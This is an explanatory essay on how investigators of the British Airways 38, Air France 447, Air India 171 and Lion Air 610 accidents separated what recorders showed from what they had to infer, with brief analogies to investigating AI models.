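They tested the heat exchanger first, by injecting water into cold fuel, where it froze into a concentrated mass of crystals. As little as 25 millilitres of water could restrict the flow. At a flow of 6,000 pounds per hour, this happened only if the fuel in the tank was at −15 °C or colder. Reducing the flow to idle always cleared the blockage, because the hot oil then melted the ice. But the water was about 100 times as concentrated as in the certification tests, so these results did not show that ordinary fuel could cause a blockage.

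The investigators next tested fuel with a target water content of 90 parts per million, fairly close to their estimated maximum of about 70 for the fuel loaded in Beijing. After three hours at −12 °C or −20 °C, a layer of soft ice one or two millimetres thick had formed inside the pipes. Very little formed at −34 °C. Ice crystals cling to surfaces and to each other between −5 °C and −20 °C, which the investigators called the "sticky range".

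They then increased the flow to see if the ice would break away. After three hours of ice growth, there was no sign of a blockage at 10,000 pounds per hour. After six hours, ice came loose in two tests and reduced the flow to 11,000 pounds per hour in one and 6,000 in the other. But the heat exchanger had no hot oil in it during those two tests, and ice on a pump's inlet screen was also restricting the fuel. In the clearest test with hot oil, released ice blocked part of the heat exchanger, but 17,000 pounds per hour still got through, about three times what the engines received at Heathrow.

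The tests showed that each step was possible, but none reproduced the whole sequence as severely as on the accident flight. The results also varied a lot. Several six-hour runs with the same batch of fuel at −20 °C left anything from very little ice to a six-millimetre layer along the bottom of the pipe.

Rolls-Royce ran a similar engine at Derby with metal plates restricting its fuel supply at different points. The results indicated that a blockage at the heat exchanger would have stopped the engine accelerating almost at once. Since the engines had accelerated normally three times, any ice there must have arrived suddenly during the fourth acceleration.

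One result from Derby did not fit this account. The recorded data matched a restriction at least 25 feet further back, in the aircraft's own pipes, better than one at the heat exchanger. With the test plate that far back, the engine could draw on fuel already in the pipe for three accelerations before losing power on the fourth. Sleight and Carter suggested that the mismatch arose because the test used warm fuel and rigid plates, whereas ice moves and packs together. They also found nowhere in those pipes that would collect enough ice. Their explanation for the mismatch is reasonable, but the engine tests did not confirm it.

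Reproducing a failure shows that something could have caused it, but not that it did, so investigators still needed evidence connecting the ice to this flight. The same was true of the chilled rudder valve in the USAir 427 investigation, and it is true of re-running an AI model to see whether it repeats an action, as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude in 2026.

### Comparing the flight with 175,000 others

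Water is always present in jet fuel, and airliners often fly through very cold air. To find out what was different about this flight, the AAIB formed a team of statisticians from the research company QinetiQ and specialists from Boeing, Rolls-Royce and British Airways. They developed their methods on 600 flights and about 350 parameters, then applied them to 13,500 flights. Other airlines contributed summaries of their own results instead of sensitive QAR data. The comparison eventually covered about 175,000 Boeing 777 flights.

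The fuel's unusually low minimum temperature mattered much less than it first seemed to. AVweb's *Boeing 777 Heathrow Crash Update* reported that fuel had reached −34 °C or colder on fewer than 0.2 percent of about 140,000 flights. At that stage, according to FlightGlobal, the team was still looking for unusual combinations of parameters. Rig tests showed that ice barely accumulates at −34 °C, and Sleight and Carter concluded that the minimum temperature was not a causal factor, although it helped to keep the fuel cold until the approach.

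Flight 38 stood out in the end for its combination of low fuel flow in the cruise, high flow on the approach, and cold fuel during the approach. The average flow in the cruise was about 7,000 pounds per hour per engine. The crew had made two climbs gently for the passengers' comfort, which kept the flow below 9,000 pounds per hour even during the climbs. On the approach, the flow peaked at 12,288 pounds per hour, less than half a minute before the right engine lost power.

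The accident flight was the only one of 35,000 with Rolls-Royce engines to combine these features so strongly, but two of 142,000 flights with Pratt & Whitney engines also had them. The report's numbered findings, in a copy posted by the FAA (2022), nevertheless describe the flight as unique among all 175,000 flights.

A unique combination is weak evidence by itself, because with 350 parameters, almost any flight will have one. This combination deserves more weight because the rig tests showed a physical reason for it: ice built up at low flow, a higher flow could dislodge it, and cold fuel kept it from melting. However, the two teams shared results as they worked, so they did not reach the same conclusion completely independently.

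### Delta 18

On 26 November 2008, Delta Air Lines Flight 18, another 777 with the same type of engine, was flying from Shanghai to Atlanta when its right engine lost power at 39,000 feet. About an hour earlier, a climb had raised the fuel flow from about 6,900 to 10,900 pounds per hour, and then the oil temperature had risen and the oil pressure had fallen. When the autothrottle later commanded slightly more power, the fuel flow dropped to about 5,000 pounds per hour and stayed restricted for 23 minutes. The engine recovered when the crew reduced thrust to idle during a descent.

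This was much better evidence than another rig test. The recorders had captured the oil readings before, during and after the blockage, which they had not done at Heathrow. The recovery at idle also matched the rig results, and Boeing had already issued a procedure that September telling pilots to try idle thrust if an engine failed to respond. The high-pressure pump had cavitation damage in a similar place to the Heathrow pumps, but more severe. In its second interim report, in March 2009, the AAIB noted that the phase of flight and weather differed, but the fuel was at a similar temperature when power was lost (−22 °C on both flights).

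But Delta 18 also weakened the argument from uniqueness. Its combination of fuel temperatures and flows occurred on 0.3 percent of flights, which would be about a hundred flights with Rolls-Royce engines alone. The team found no others with a comparable loss of fuel, so the conditions seem to have made a blockage possible but not likely. Some flights may have had smaller blockages that cleared unnoticed when the pilots reduced thrust to descend. Sleight and Carter acknowledged that they did not fully understand why the other flights had avoided a similar loss, and pointed to the apparent randomness of the ice in the tests.

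### How certain the AAIB was

The AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 1/2010* (2010) lists four "probable causal factors" in its summary. First, ice had come loose and restricted fuel flow at the heat exchangers of both engines. Second, the ice had formed from water naturally present in the fuel, during a long period of low flow. Third, the heat exchanger met the certification requirements but was vulnerable to a sudden concentration of soft ice. Fourth, the requirements did not cover this because the risk was unrecognised.

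The AAIB "determined" that the blockage on the right engine was at the heat exchanger, but called this only the "most likely" location on the left. It could not completely exclude a blockage elsewhere on the left, though it considered it very unlikely that separate causes had affected the two engines within seven seconds of each other.

The falling fuel flow, the open valves and the pump marks were direct evidence, but investigators had to infer that ice had formed on this flight, broken loose and reached the heat exchangers. They could not establish exactly what released it, and suggested the engine accelerations, perhaps helped by turbulence, changes in pitch or warming around the pipes. "Probable" fairly describes the account as a whole, but "determined" seems slightly strong even for the right engine, because investigators located the ice there from a few oil readings, the tests and the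 resemblance to Delta 18.

It was also enough to act on. Rolls-Royce redesigned the heat exchanger so that its tube ends no longer stuck out into the incoming fuel, and the European regulator ordered airlines to fit the new version by January 2011. The AAIB recommended that regulators require FDRs to record the position of the fuel metering valves, and that Boeing shorten the delay before data reached the QAR. These recording changes would protect the evidence that had revealed a blockage, but investigators would still have to infer that the blockage was ice.

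## Air France 447 and Air India 171: what recorders leave out about the crew

A sensor could have measured ice in a fuel pipe, but a crew's behaviour is harder to record. Investigators may need to know what the pilots perceived, which of them acted, and why. They can have excellent evidence of one of these and almost none of the others.

Early on 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, disappeared over the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. No radar covered the area, and the crew sent no distress message. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, found the wreckage in April 2011 at a depth of 3,900 metres, and its salvage team raised both recorders a month later. Investigators had worked for almost two years without the recorders, so the accident is an unusual test of what recorders add.

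### Debris and maintenance messages

During its last minutes, the aircraft automatically reported faults to Air France's maintenance centre. The messages indicated that the aircraft's computers had received inconsistent speeds and then shut down several automatic systems, including the autopilot. About three hours after the accident, before anyone had sent out a search aircraft, an officer at the centre thought the problems were in the Pitot probes, according to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). A Pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air, which computers use to calculate airspeed. If ice blocks the tube, the calculated speed drops.

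Investigators used the floating debris to work out how the flight ended. French and Brazilian ships collected about 1,000 pieces, which investigators arranged in a hangar by their position on the aircraft. The pieces came from both sides and from nose to tail. Galleys and toilet doors had crumpled vertically throughout the cabin, and the floor of the crew's rest compartment had bent upwards. The aircraft had evidently hit the water intact, nose up and descending fast. Some passenger oxygen mask containers had deformed with their covers shut, so the cabin had not lost pressure. Marks on a piece of wing fairing showed that the flaps were retracted.

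This was enough for the BEA to act on. In its *Interim Report n°2 on the accident on 1st June 2009*, which covered the investigation up to the end of November 2009, it asked Europe's regulator to study high-altitude clouds and revise the certification criteria for equipment such as Pitot probes. Most of the known cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise had happened outside the conditions those criteria covered.

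But investigators had evidence only of how the emergency began and how it ended. The crew had presumably acted during the about four minutes in between, and the maintenance messages reported equipment faults, not what the pilots did.

One message did seem to reveal a crew action. It indicated that a flight-path symbol was unavailable on the pilots' displays. Investigators believed the aircraft sent this message only if the crew had selected the mode that uses the symbol, so they inferred that someone had. The FDR later showed that nobody had selected it. The investigators had misunderstood when the aircraft sends the message, and they could not have discovered their mistake from the message itself.

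### What the recorders changed

At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat said, "I have the controls". The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier. The co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. From 2:10:51, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The co-pilot selected full thrust and continued to pull up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

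This record shows that the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Engineers also simulated the start of the emergency and found that the turbulence was light and that the co-pilot's inputs accounted for most of the climb. If he had done nothing, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. Without the record, people might have blamed a violent storm or a long loss of speed data.

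The recorders also left little doubt about who had acted. Each pilot in an A330 has a separate sidestick, and the FDR stored the inputs from each, including when both pilots moved their sticks at once. The movements of the control surfaces matched these inputs throughout the flight, so investigators had little reason to ask whether the aircraft had responded correctly to its pilots, a question that took years to answer for USAir 427.

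### Reconstructing the right-hand display

Air France 447's FDR stored about 1,300 parameters, but it normally stored only the airspeeds shown on the left-hand display and on the standby instrument in the middle. The co-pilot, who was flying, sat on the right. If the left-hand speed became invalid, the FDR stored the right-hand speed in its place but did not mark the change.

This matters because a pilot who pulls up in response to a false reading has made a different mistake from one who disregards a correct one. Better instruments might help the first pilot, while the second might need better training.

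The salvage team had recovered the aircraft's two guidance computers, which compare the speed sources and reject any that seem wrong. Their memories still held failure messages, but without accurate times. Analysts put the messages in order by matching them with the FDR, the CVR and the maintenance messages, then worked out when the right-hand speed could have been wrong. They concluded that the right-hand probe began to freeze between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05 and had cleared for good by 2:10:46. It also cleared at least once in between, but they could not establish for how long.

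The BEA therefore prepared two possible histories of the right-hand speed, one assuming the longest blockage that fitted the evidence and one assuming the shortest, but could not determine which was more likely. At some point the right-hand display had also used a third speed source, which took longer to recover. The BEA could establish only that the co-pilot's speed reading was wrong for no more than 61 seconds.

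The flight director was harder to reconstruct. This is a pair of crossbars on each pilot's display that indicates how to move the controls to follow a chosen path. The FDR stored whether the bars were visible but not where they were. Engineers recalculated their positions from the guidance modes and the two speed histories, which gave a range of positions for most of the first minute and a half. The results were more troubling than the airspeed:

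| Time | Vertical guidance when the bars were visible |
|---|---|
| Before 2:10:08 | Hold altitude |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Capture a cruising altitude |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

For nearly all of the 54 seconds that the stall warning sounded, the flight director bars were directing the pilots to climb, when they needed to push the nose down. The BEA listed this as one possible reason the pilots ignored the warning, but it could not establish that the co-pilot had followed the bars, or that either pilot had noticed them disappear and return.

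Another misleading indication may have come from the arrow beside the speed scale, which predicts the aircraft's speed ten seconds ahead. When the right-hand probe cleared, the calculated speed jumped, and for several seconds the arrow may have shown a strong acceleration just as the stall warning began. The pilot may never have looked at the arrow, but if he did, he might have thought the aircraft was flying too fast.

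A reconstructed display shows what was available to a pilot, not what he took in. The same limit applies to sounds recorded directly. On Air France 447, the stall warning is plainly audible on the CVR, yet neither pilot mentioned it. The bureau could not tell whether they failed to hear it, failed to recognise it or decided that it was false. Two brief stall warnings at the start of the emergency had given them some reason to distrust it. After the first minute the warning also became misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed was too low for the computers to treat as valid, and started again when the co-pilot lowered the nose and the speed became valid.

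In 2011, once it had the recorders, the BEA formed a new group of pilots, a cognitive scientist, a doctor and its own investigators to study why the crew had behaved as they did. Some of the best evidence came from the crew's training records. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The BEA concluded that the failure had completely surprised them and that they "likely never understood" that they had simply lost three sources of airspeed. This explanation is broadly convincing, but the report gives six possible reasons why the crew did not respond to the stall warning, and the evidence does not show which of them applied.

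The bureau recommended that regulators require FDRs to store the flight parameters displayed on the right-hand side as well as the left, and the positions of the flight director bars. It also asked them to consider requiring FDRs to record speed and motion data from every source that the aircraft's systems use. Those changes would have replaced most of the reconstruction with measurements. The bureau also asked for a camera, because the additional data would not have shown which lines of text the crew had cleared from the warning screen or whether anyone had tried to re-engage the autopilot.

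### Two fuel switches at Ahmedabad

On 12 June 2025, Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London Gatwick, crashed about half a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad. The accident killed 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report a month later.

According to that report, the two engines' fuel switches moved from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart, about three seconds after lift-off. Both engines lost thrust. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. About ten seconds after the first movement, the switches began to return to RUN, and the engines started to relight, but the aircraft was too low to recover. The report did not identify either speaker. As James (2026) pointed out in *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks,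 court told*, it also did not explain how or why the switches had moved.

The recorded change of both fuel switches to CUTOFF is strong evidence of why the engines failed, since that position shuts off the fuel, but it is much weaker evidence of who moved the switches. An FDR stores an electrical signal that indicates a switch's position. The signal would be the same whether the captain moved the switch, the first officer moved it, or something knocked it out of position. A wiring fault might also change the signal without the switch moving.

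The one-second interval fits a person moving two switches in turn. But it does not identify the person, and it cannot by itself rule out a fault that affected one circuit and then the other. Investigators found both switches at RUN in the wreckage, which agrees with the recorded movements but would also be true if the switches had never left RUN.

The conversation also doesn't establish who moved the switches. The pilot who asked the question believed that the other had cut off the fuel. He may have seen his colleague do it, or he may have noticed the switches at CUTOFF and assumed that his colleague was responsible. The denial could be true, a lie, or an honest mistake by someone who had moved the switches without realising it. Each pilot has a separate microphone, so investigators can probably tell who said what, but they would still have to decide whom to believe.

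### The rival explanations

Accidental contact now seems less likely. The fuel switches have a lock, so a pilot has to lift each one before moving it. In 2018 the FAA warned that the locks were disengaged on some similar switches on Boeing aircraft, and Air India did not carry out the suggested inspections because they were not mandatory. But in July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). The investigators were still examining the larger unit that contains the switches and the thrust levers.

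The explanation that attracted the most attention is that the captain moved the switches. The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026), a Reuters story, describes an early assessment by US officials that the pilots' dialogue supported this view. The Indian bureau replied at the time that it was too early for definite conclusions. The officials may have relied on details of the recording that are not public, such as which pilot asked the question, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that support is. Even if the captain did move the switches, he might have done so deliberately or confused one action with another.

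The Federation of Indian Pilots defends an electrical explanation. Chitra reports in *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* that the federation ran its own simulator tests, which suggested that the switches had stayed at RUN during the first seconds of the flight. Engineers told Chitra that the evidence pointed to a possible failure of a system or the electrical supply. The federation is right that a recorded switch position is only a signal, but its explanation also has to account for two separate changes in that signal, their later reversal, and a pilot who asked during the emergency why his colleague had cut off the fuel. A simulator cannot reproduce an unknown electrical fault unless somebody has programmed it in. As with the rudder simulations for USAir 427, a match would show only that the explanation is possible.

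Some of that other evidence may exist. The cockpit microphone might have picked up the sound of a switch moving past its lock, and an engine's computers may have stored when they received the command to close the fuel valves. Free Press Journal's *Jet Engine Manufacturer GE Aerospace Submits AI-171 Engines' Analysis To AAIB* reported in June 2026 that GE Aerospace had examined the engines for mechanical or electrical failure and delivered its analysis. In July, the bureau was still waiting for an analysis of data that specialists had retrieved from an engine monitoring unit only in May.

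To study the crew, the bureau interviewed other Air India 787 pilots and people who had flown with the two men. It also commissioned a psychological autopsy, an attempt to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind from records and accounts from people who knew them. In the court filing that The Express Tribune described, the bureau did not reveal whom the study examined or what it found. It complained that public speculation about the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive". The filing came in a lawsuit brought by the captain's father, who said that officials had implied during an earlier visit that his son had cut off the fuel.

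*Air India Crash* (Jain, 2026) reported that India's Supreme Court also asked the government to let the pilots' federation submit material to the investigation. The bureau had promised a draft of its final report by October 2026 but missed that date. On 18 November the government's lawyer told the court that the report needed another two to three weeks. *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe nearing completion* (IANS, 2026) reported that the court had allowed two more weeks. By late November there was still no final report, and so no official finding about who or what moved the switches.

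### Perception, action and reason

On Flight 447, investigators knew which pilot had acted, could partly reconstruct what he saw, and had to infer why he kept pulling up. On Flight 171, the public evidence does not even establish who acted. Progress in working out who acted, what they saw, or why they acted may help little with the next of these questions.

In October 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767, dived into the Atlantic off Massachusetts, killing all 217 people aboard. The FDR recorded the elevators moving to lower the nose and, later, both engine levers moving to cutoff. On the CVR, the captain asked whether the other pilot had shut down the engines. The NTSB could be fairly confident about who had started the dive, because the captain had left the cockpit and the relief first officer was at the controls. In 2002 it attributed the accident to the relief first officer's control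 inputs but said it had not determined the reason for them. Egypt's investigators rejected that attribution and argued for a mechanical fault in the elevators.

The NTSB was right to keep these findings separate. A recorder may provide strong evidence of what someone did, but investigators usually have to infer why from what the person knew, said and had done before. Cockpit speech and an AI agent's chain of thought can help, but neither directly measures the reason. When the action is clear and no reason was recorded, investigators will be tempted to assume the motive that makes the best story.

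### The dispute over cockpit cameras

A cockpit camera could provide some of the missing evidence. In 2000, after the EgyptAir accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to require crash-protected image recorders in airliner cockpits. The BEA asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, for a recorder that would film the whole instrument panel. The BEA complained that investigators had made many such recommendations over ten years "without any real progress having been made".

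The safety boards argue that investigators spend months reconstructing facts that a few pictures would show. In February 2019, an Atlas Air 767 freighter dived into a bay near Houston, killing all three people aboard. The FDR showed that somebody had activated the go-around mode, which adds thrust and raises the nose, although nothing suggested the crew wanted it. The NTSB concluded that the first officer had probably bumped the switch with his wrist or watch while holding a nearby lever. It had to infer this from the cockpit layout, and it repeated its request for cameras.

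Pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association in the United States and the international federation IFALPA, have long opposed cockpit cameras. They object that pilots would be filmed throughout their working lives for the sake of an accident that very few will ever have. They also fear that airlines would use the images for discipline, or that somebody would leak a video of a crew's last moments. The law already protects cockpit sound recordings, but in October 2011 a French author published a transcript of the Flight 447 recording that went well beyond what the BEA had released.

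The unions also argue that cameras would add little, because investigators find the cause of most accidents without them. They would rather see airlines spend the money on more FDR parameters and on preventing accidents. They add that images can mislead. A picture of a hand beside a lever does not prove that the hand moved it, and a viewer who already suspects the pilot may read too much into the picture.

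Supporters of cameras answer the privacy objection by noting that a camera can cover the instruments and controls but leave out the pilots' heads and shoulders, and that the recorder can overwrite old images as the CVR does with sound. When the BEA asked for cameras, it also asked for very strict rules on who may view the recordings. These measures would reduce the harm from a leak but not prevent one, and pilots have good reason to judge such promises by what has happened to sound recordings.

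The unions' argument for more parameters is strong for Flight 447. If the FDR had stored the flight director bars and the speed shown on the right-hand display, investigators would have had more precise evidence than a film of that display could provide. The argument is much weaker for controls that both pilots can reach. No ordinary parameter records whose hand moved a fuel switch, but a camera above the centre console could, without filming anyone's face. It could also show whether a pilot had lifted both locks deliberately or brushed against a switch. It would be much less useful for determining why a pilot moved the switches deliberately.

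Cameras can also record things that nobody thought to measure. In 2023 a Robinson R66 helicopter broke up over Australia, killing the pilot, its only occupant. Footage from a cockpit camera showed Australian investigators that the pilot had spent much of the flight using a phone, eating and drinking, which a conventional FDR would not have recorded.

Regulators have been slow to require image recorders. The FAA published a technical standard for them, but when the Air India accident revived the debate in July 2025, neither the FAA nor its European counterpart required cameras on airliners. Europe did accept images as an alternative to flight data in the simpler recorders it required on some small aircraft.

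ICAO's standards go further. They call for large airliners to record what the electronic displays show the crew and how the crew operate the switches, but only for designs whose makers applied for certification from 2023 onwards. New aircraft of older designs, including the A330 and the 787, are exempt. Even on a future airliner, a manufacturer might satisfy the rule by recording that a switch moved but not who moved it.

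## Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302: causes found in repair and design records

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea eleven minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX less than three months old. Its FDR recorded the pilots' commands separately from those of the software they were counteracting, so investigators could see which had moved the controls. They had to look elsewhere to find out why the software had received a false reading and why Boeing had let one false reading have so much effect.

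### How MCAS worked

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the MAX tended to pitch up too easily at high angles of attack. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The MAX had a vane on each side of its nose to measure the angle of attack. Each vane fed one of two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, so MCAS used data from only one vane. MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle was then above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds.

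A pilot could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. If the vane always read too high, this could repeat indefinitely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would undo each movement completely. If they undid only part of each one, the remaining movements added up.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped any nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this feature whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to push the nose down even when a pilot was pulling back. To stop MCAS, pilots were left with a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

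### A struggle recorded twice

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, follows the flight almost second by second. The FDR had stored 1,790 parameters over 19 flights, including the readings from both vanes, the trim commands from MCAS and from the pilots, and the stabiliser's position. The NTSB had called for this kind of record of command and response after Roselawn.

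As the aircraft accelerated for take-off, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right, and the difference lasted until the end of the flight. A stall warning began shaking the captain's control column as the nose lifted. His airspeed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's.

MCAS first acted when the crew retracted the flaps. They extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, but retracted them about three minutes later. After that, the FDR recorded at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up commands from the pilots. The captain kept control for about five minutes, mostly by returning the stabiliser to above 5 units (0 is fully nose-down). He then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much trim he had been applying. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units when MCAS next acted.

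| Seconds before the recording ended | Command | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 units |
| 46 | First officer, nose up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 39 | MCAS, nose down for 3 seconds, then first officer, nose up for 1 | 2.9 |
| 35 | First officer, nose up for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 27 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 18 | First officer, nose up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
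| 11 | MCAS, nose down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with about 100 pounds of force, and the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

The FDR also held data from the previous evening's flight from Denpasar to Jakarta, on which a different crew had faced the same 21-degree difference and the same repeated commands. At one point, the stabiliser stopped responding to the commands. Investigators inferred that the crew had used the cutout switches, and the captain confirmed it. When he briefly turned the motor back on, the nose-down trimming returned almost at once.

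That crew landed safely, but they had advantages that make it unfair to blame the second crew for failing to do the same. The first captain knew that mechanics had just replaced the left sensor, and he quickly worked out that his own display was wrong. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit also helped by noticing that the aircraft was diving.

### Where the 21 degrees came from

The false reading first appeared after the sensor replacement in Denpasar on 28 October. The old sensor had a break in its wiring that stopped part of it from working below about 60 °C. The new one evidently had a different fault, but the FDR stored only its output, and searchers found no identifiable piece of the new sensor in the wreckage.

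Investigators therefore traced the sensor through its paperwork. Malindo Air, a Malaysian affiliate of Lion Air, had removed it from a 737 in August 2017. That autumn Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, replaced the worn vane, recalibrated the sensor and recorded satisfactory test results. The sensor then spent ten months in storage at Batam, Indonesia.

In December 2018, a team from the NTSB, the FAA, Boeing and the sensor's manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, went to Florida and watched a technician repeat the procedure on a new sensor. The repair company used an angle-measuring instrument not listed in the manufacturer's manual. The instrument had a switch for a "relative" mode, which subtracted the angle displayed when the mode was turned on.

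To calibrate the sensor, a technician locks the vane at zero and turns an internal part, the resolver, until the instrument shows 45 degrees. The team switched the instrument to relative mode when it was showing 25 degrees. When it then showed 45, the resolver's true angle was 45 + 25, or 70 degrees. The sensor read 25 degrees too high throughout its range but still passed the manual's tests. It contained two resolvers, and both could end up with the same error, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

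As with the ice tests for British Airways 38, this showed only that the explanation was possible. A submission published by the US Senate Commerce Committee argued that investigators had neglected at least three other plausible explanations. Without the sensor, nobody can exclude them all. But miscalibration explains why the error appeared with this sensor and stayed almost constant over two flights, and any other explanation must account for both facts. Investigators might similarly use an AI model's training records to find out how it acquired a fault.

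### What the mechanics and crews wrote down

The engineer who fitted the sensor in Denpasar should have caught the error. The test required moving the vane to three positions and reading the angle at each, but the engineer did not record the readings. The engineer later gave investigators photographs meant to show the work, but in one the cockpit clock showed a time before the new sensor had arrived, and others were of a different aircraft.

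To find out whether the test worked, investigators fitted another MAX with a sensor that was off by about 33 degrees. With the vane at zero, the display read −31.9 degrees, outside the manual's limit of 5 degrees either way. A sensor off by 21 degrees should also have failed. This strongly suggests that the engineer skipped the test or did it wrongly, but KNKT said only that it could not determine whether the engineer had done it properly.

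Mechanics in Jakarta had another chance to find the fault that night. The captain of the flight from Denpasar reported disagreeing airspeeds, disagreeing altitudes and a warning light for the pressure that gives the control column its artificial feel. He did not report the stall warning, which had lasted the whole flight, or the cutout switches, which someone had returned to normal after landing. The engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure system, cleaned a connector and released the aircraft. The troubleshooting instructions for the reported airspeed and altitude problems did not call for checking the vane's angle.

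The captain had also filed an electronic safety report, which mentioned that the trim system was "running to the wrong direction". Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

An alert called AOA DISAGREE might have led the engineer to the sensor, because its troubleshooting instructions included an angle check. Boeing had intended the alert to work on every MAX, but the software enabled it only for the roughly 20 percent of airlines that had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

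The CVR did not record the accident crew discussing the earlier faults, and KNKT inferred that they might not have known about them. They could have read the log without talking about it, but it contained no record of the stall warning or the repeated nose-down trim.

### Testing the workload

In December 2018 the investigators, with representatives of Boeing, Lion Air and the Indonesian and US regulators, recreated the flights in Boeing's engineering simulator. The crews could control the aircraft if they countered MCAS fully with the trim switches, and using the cutout switches solved the problem. But if they used short trim inputs like the first officer's, they could not hold altitude by pulling on the column. After two full MCAS movements with no correction, one participant called the column "too heavy".

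The simulator crews also found it hard to complete the checklist for unreliable airspeed. One step required the aircraft to be "in trim and stabilized" before they compared the airspeed indicators, but MCAS kept preventing that. They found the recreated radio calls distracting too. On the real flight, the crew reported a flight control problem but never declared an emergency, and after the report the controller gave them eight heading instructions.

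As with the wake flights in the USAir 427 investigation, the participants knew what would happen, so the sessions probably understated the difficulty. The sessions also could not show how this crew would cope. Investigators used the pilots' training records for that. Instructors had noted that the first officer had trouble with manual flying and with identifying the right checklist. On the accident flight, he found the page more than three minutes after the captain first asked for the procedure.

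### Why Boeing accepted one sensor

Certification rules require a failure that would prevent a safe landing to be "extremely improbable", but are less strict about failures that a crew can handle. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as a failure that a crew could handle, so it did not have to give MCAS a second sensor. That classification depended on pilots recognising the problem and reacting within a few seconds.

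Boeing had tested that assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor failure that would make MCAS move it. The NTSB pointed out in September 2019 that the test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and disagreeing instruments that came with the real failure. In 2020 a US House committee disclosed that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of pilots' manuals and training, so pilots had to diagnose a system they had not heard of.

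KNKT listed nine contributing factors, and most of them rested on documents and tests rather than the recorders:

| Contributing factor | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses were wrong | Safety assessments, the two flights |
| Those assumptions, and an incomplete review of the cockpit alerts, made one sensor seem acceptable | Safety assessments |
| MCAS relied on one sensor | Design documents |
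| Manuals and training did not cover MCAS or explain the use of trim in enough detail | Manuals, training material |
| The AOA DISAGREE alert did not work | Software requirements, Boeing's 2017 review |
| The replacement sensor had a calibration error | Repair records, FDR, workshop test |
| KNKT could not determine whether the engineer tested the new sensor properly | Maintenance records, photographs, test on another MAX |
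| The log omitted the stall warning and the runaway-stabiliser procedure | Log, interviews, FDR |
| The crew could not manage the alerts, repeated MCAS commands and radio calls | Both recorders, training records, simulator |

According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance as issues*, investigators told a press conference that the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine factors had been absent. That is easy to believe of the sensor and MCAS, but harder to establish for the incomplete log, because a better entry would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The item about the installation test is as much a gap in the evidence as a cause.

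In its later review of the MAX, FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and its repeated commands as the second. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once each time the angle rises too high.

### Six companies and two authorities

The evidence for these findings came from two authorities and at least six companies. Lion Air had the crew's training records, and its maintenance contractor, Batam Aero Technic, had the old sensor and the records of its replacement. Malindo Air had data from the replacement sensor's previous aircraft. Xtra Aerospace had the repair records, Collins had the calibration manual, and Boeing had the design documents and the simulator. The FAA had certification files, and Indonesia's air traffic service had radio recordings and tracking data.

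Indonesian law gave KNKT authority over the organisations in Indonesia, but not over a workshop in Florida. Annex 13 requires countries to hand over information, so Malaysia and the United States had to obtain it from their own companies. Australia and Singapore also helped to read the recorders, a role the ATSB describes in *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737*.

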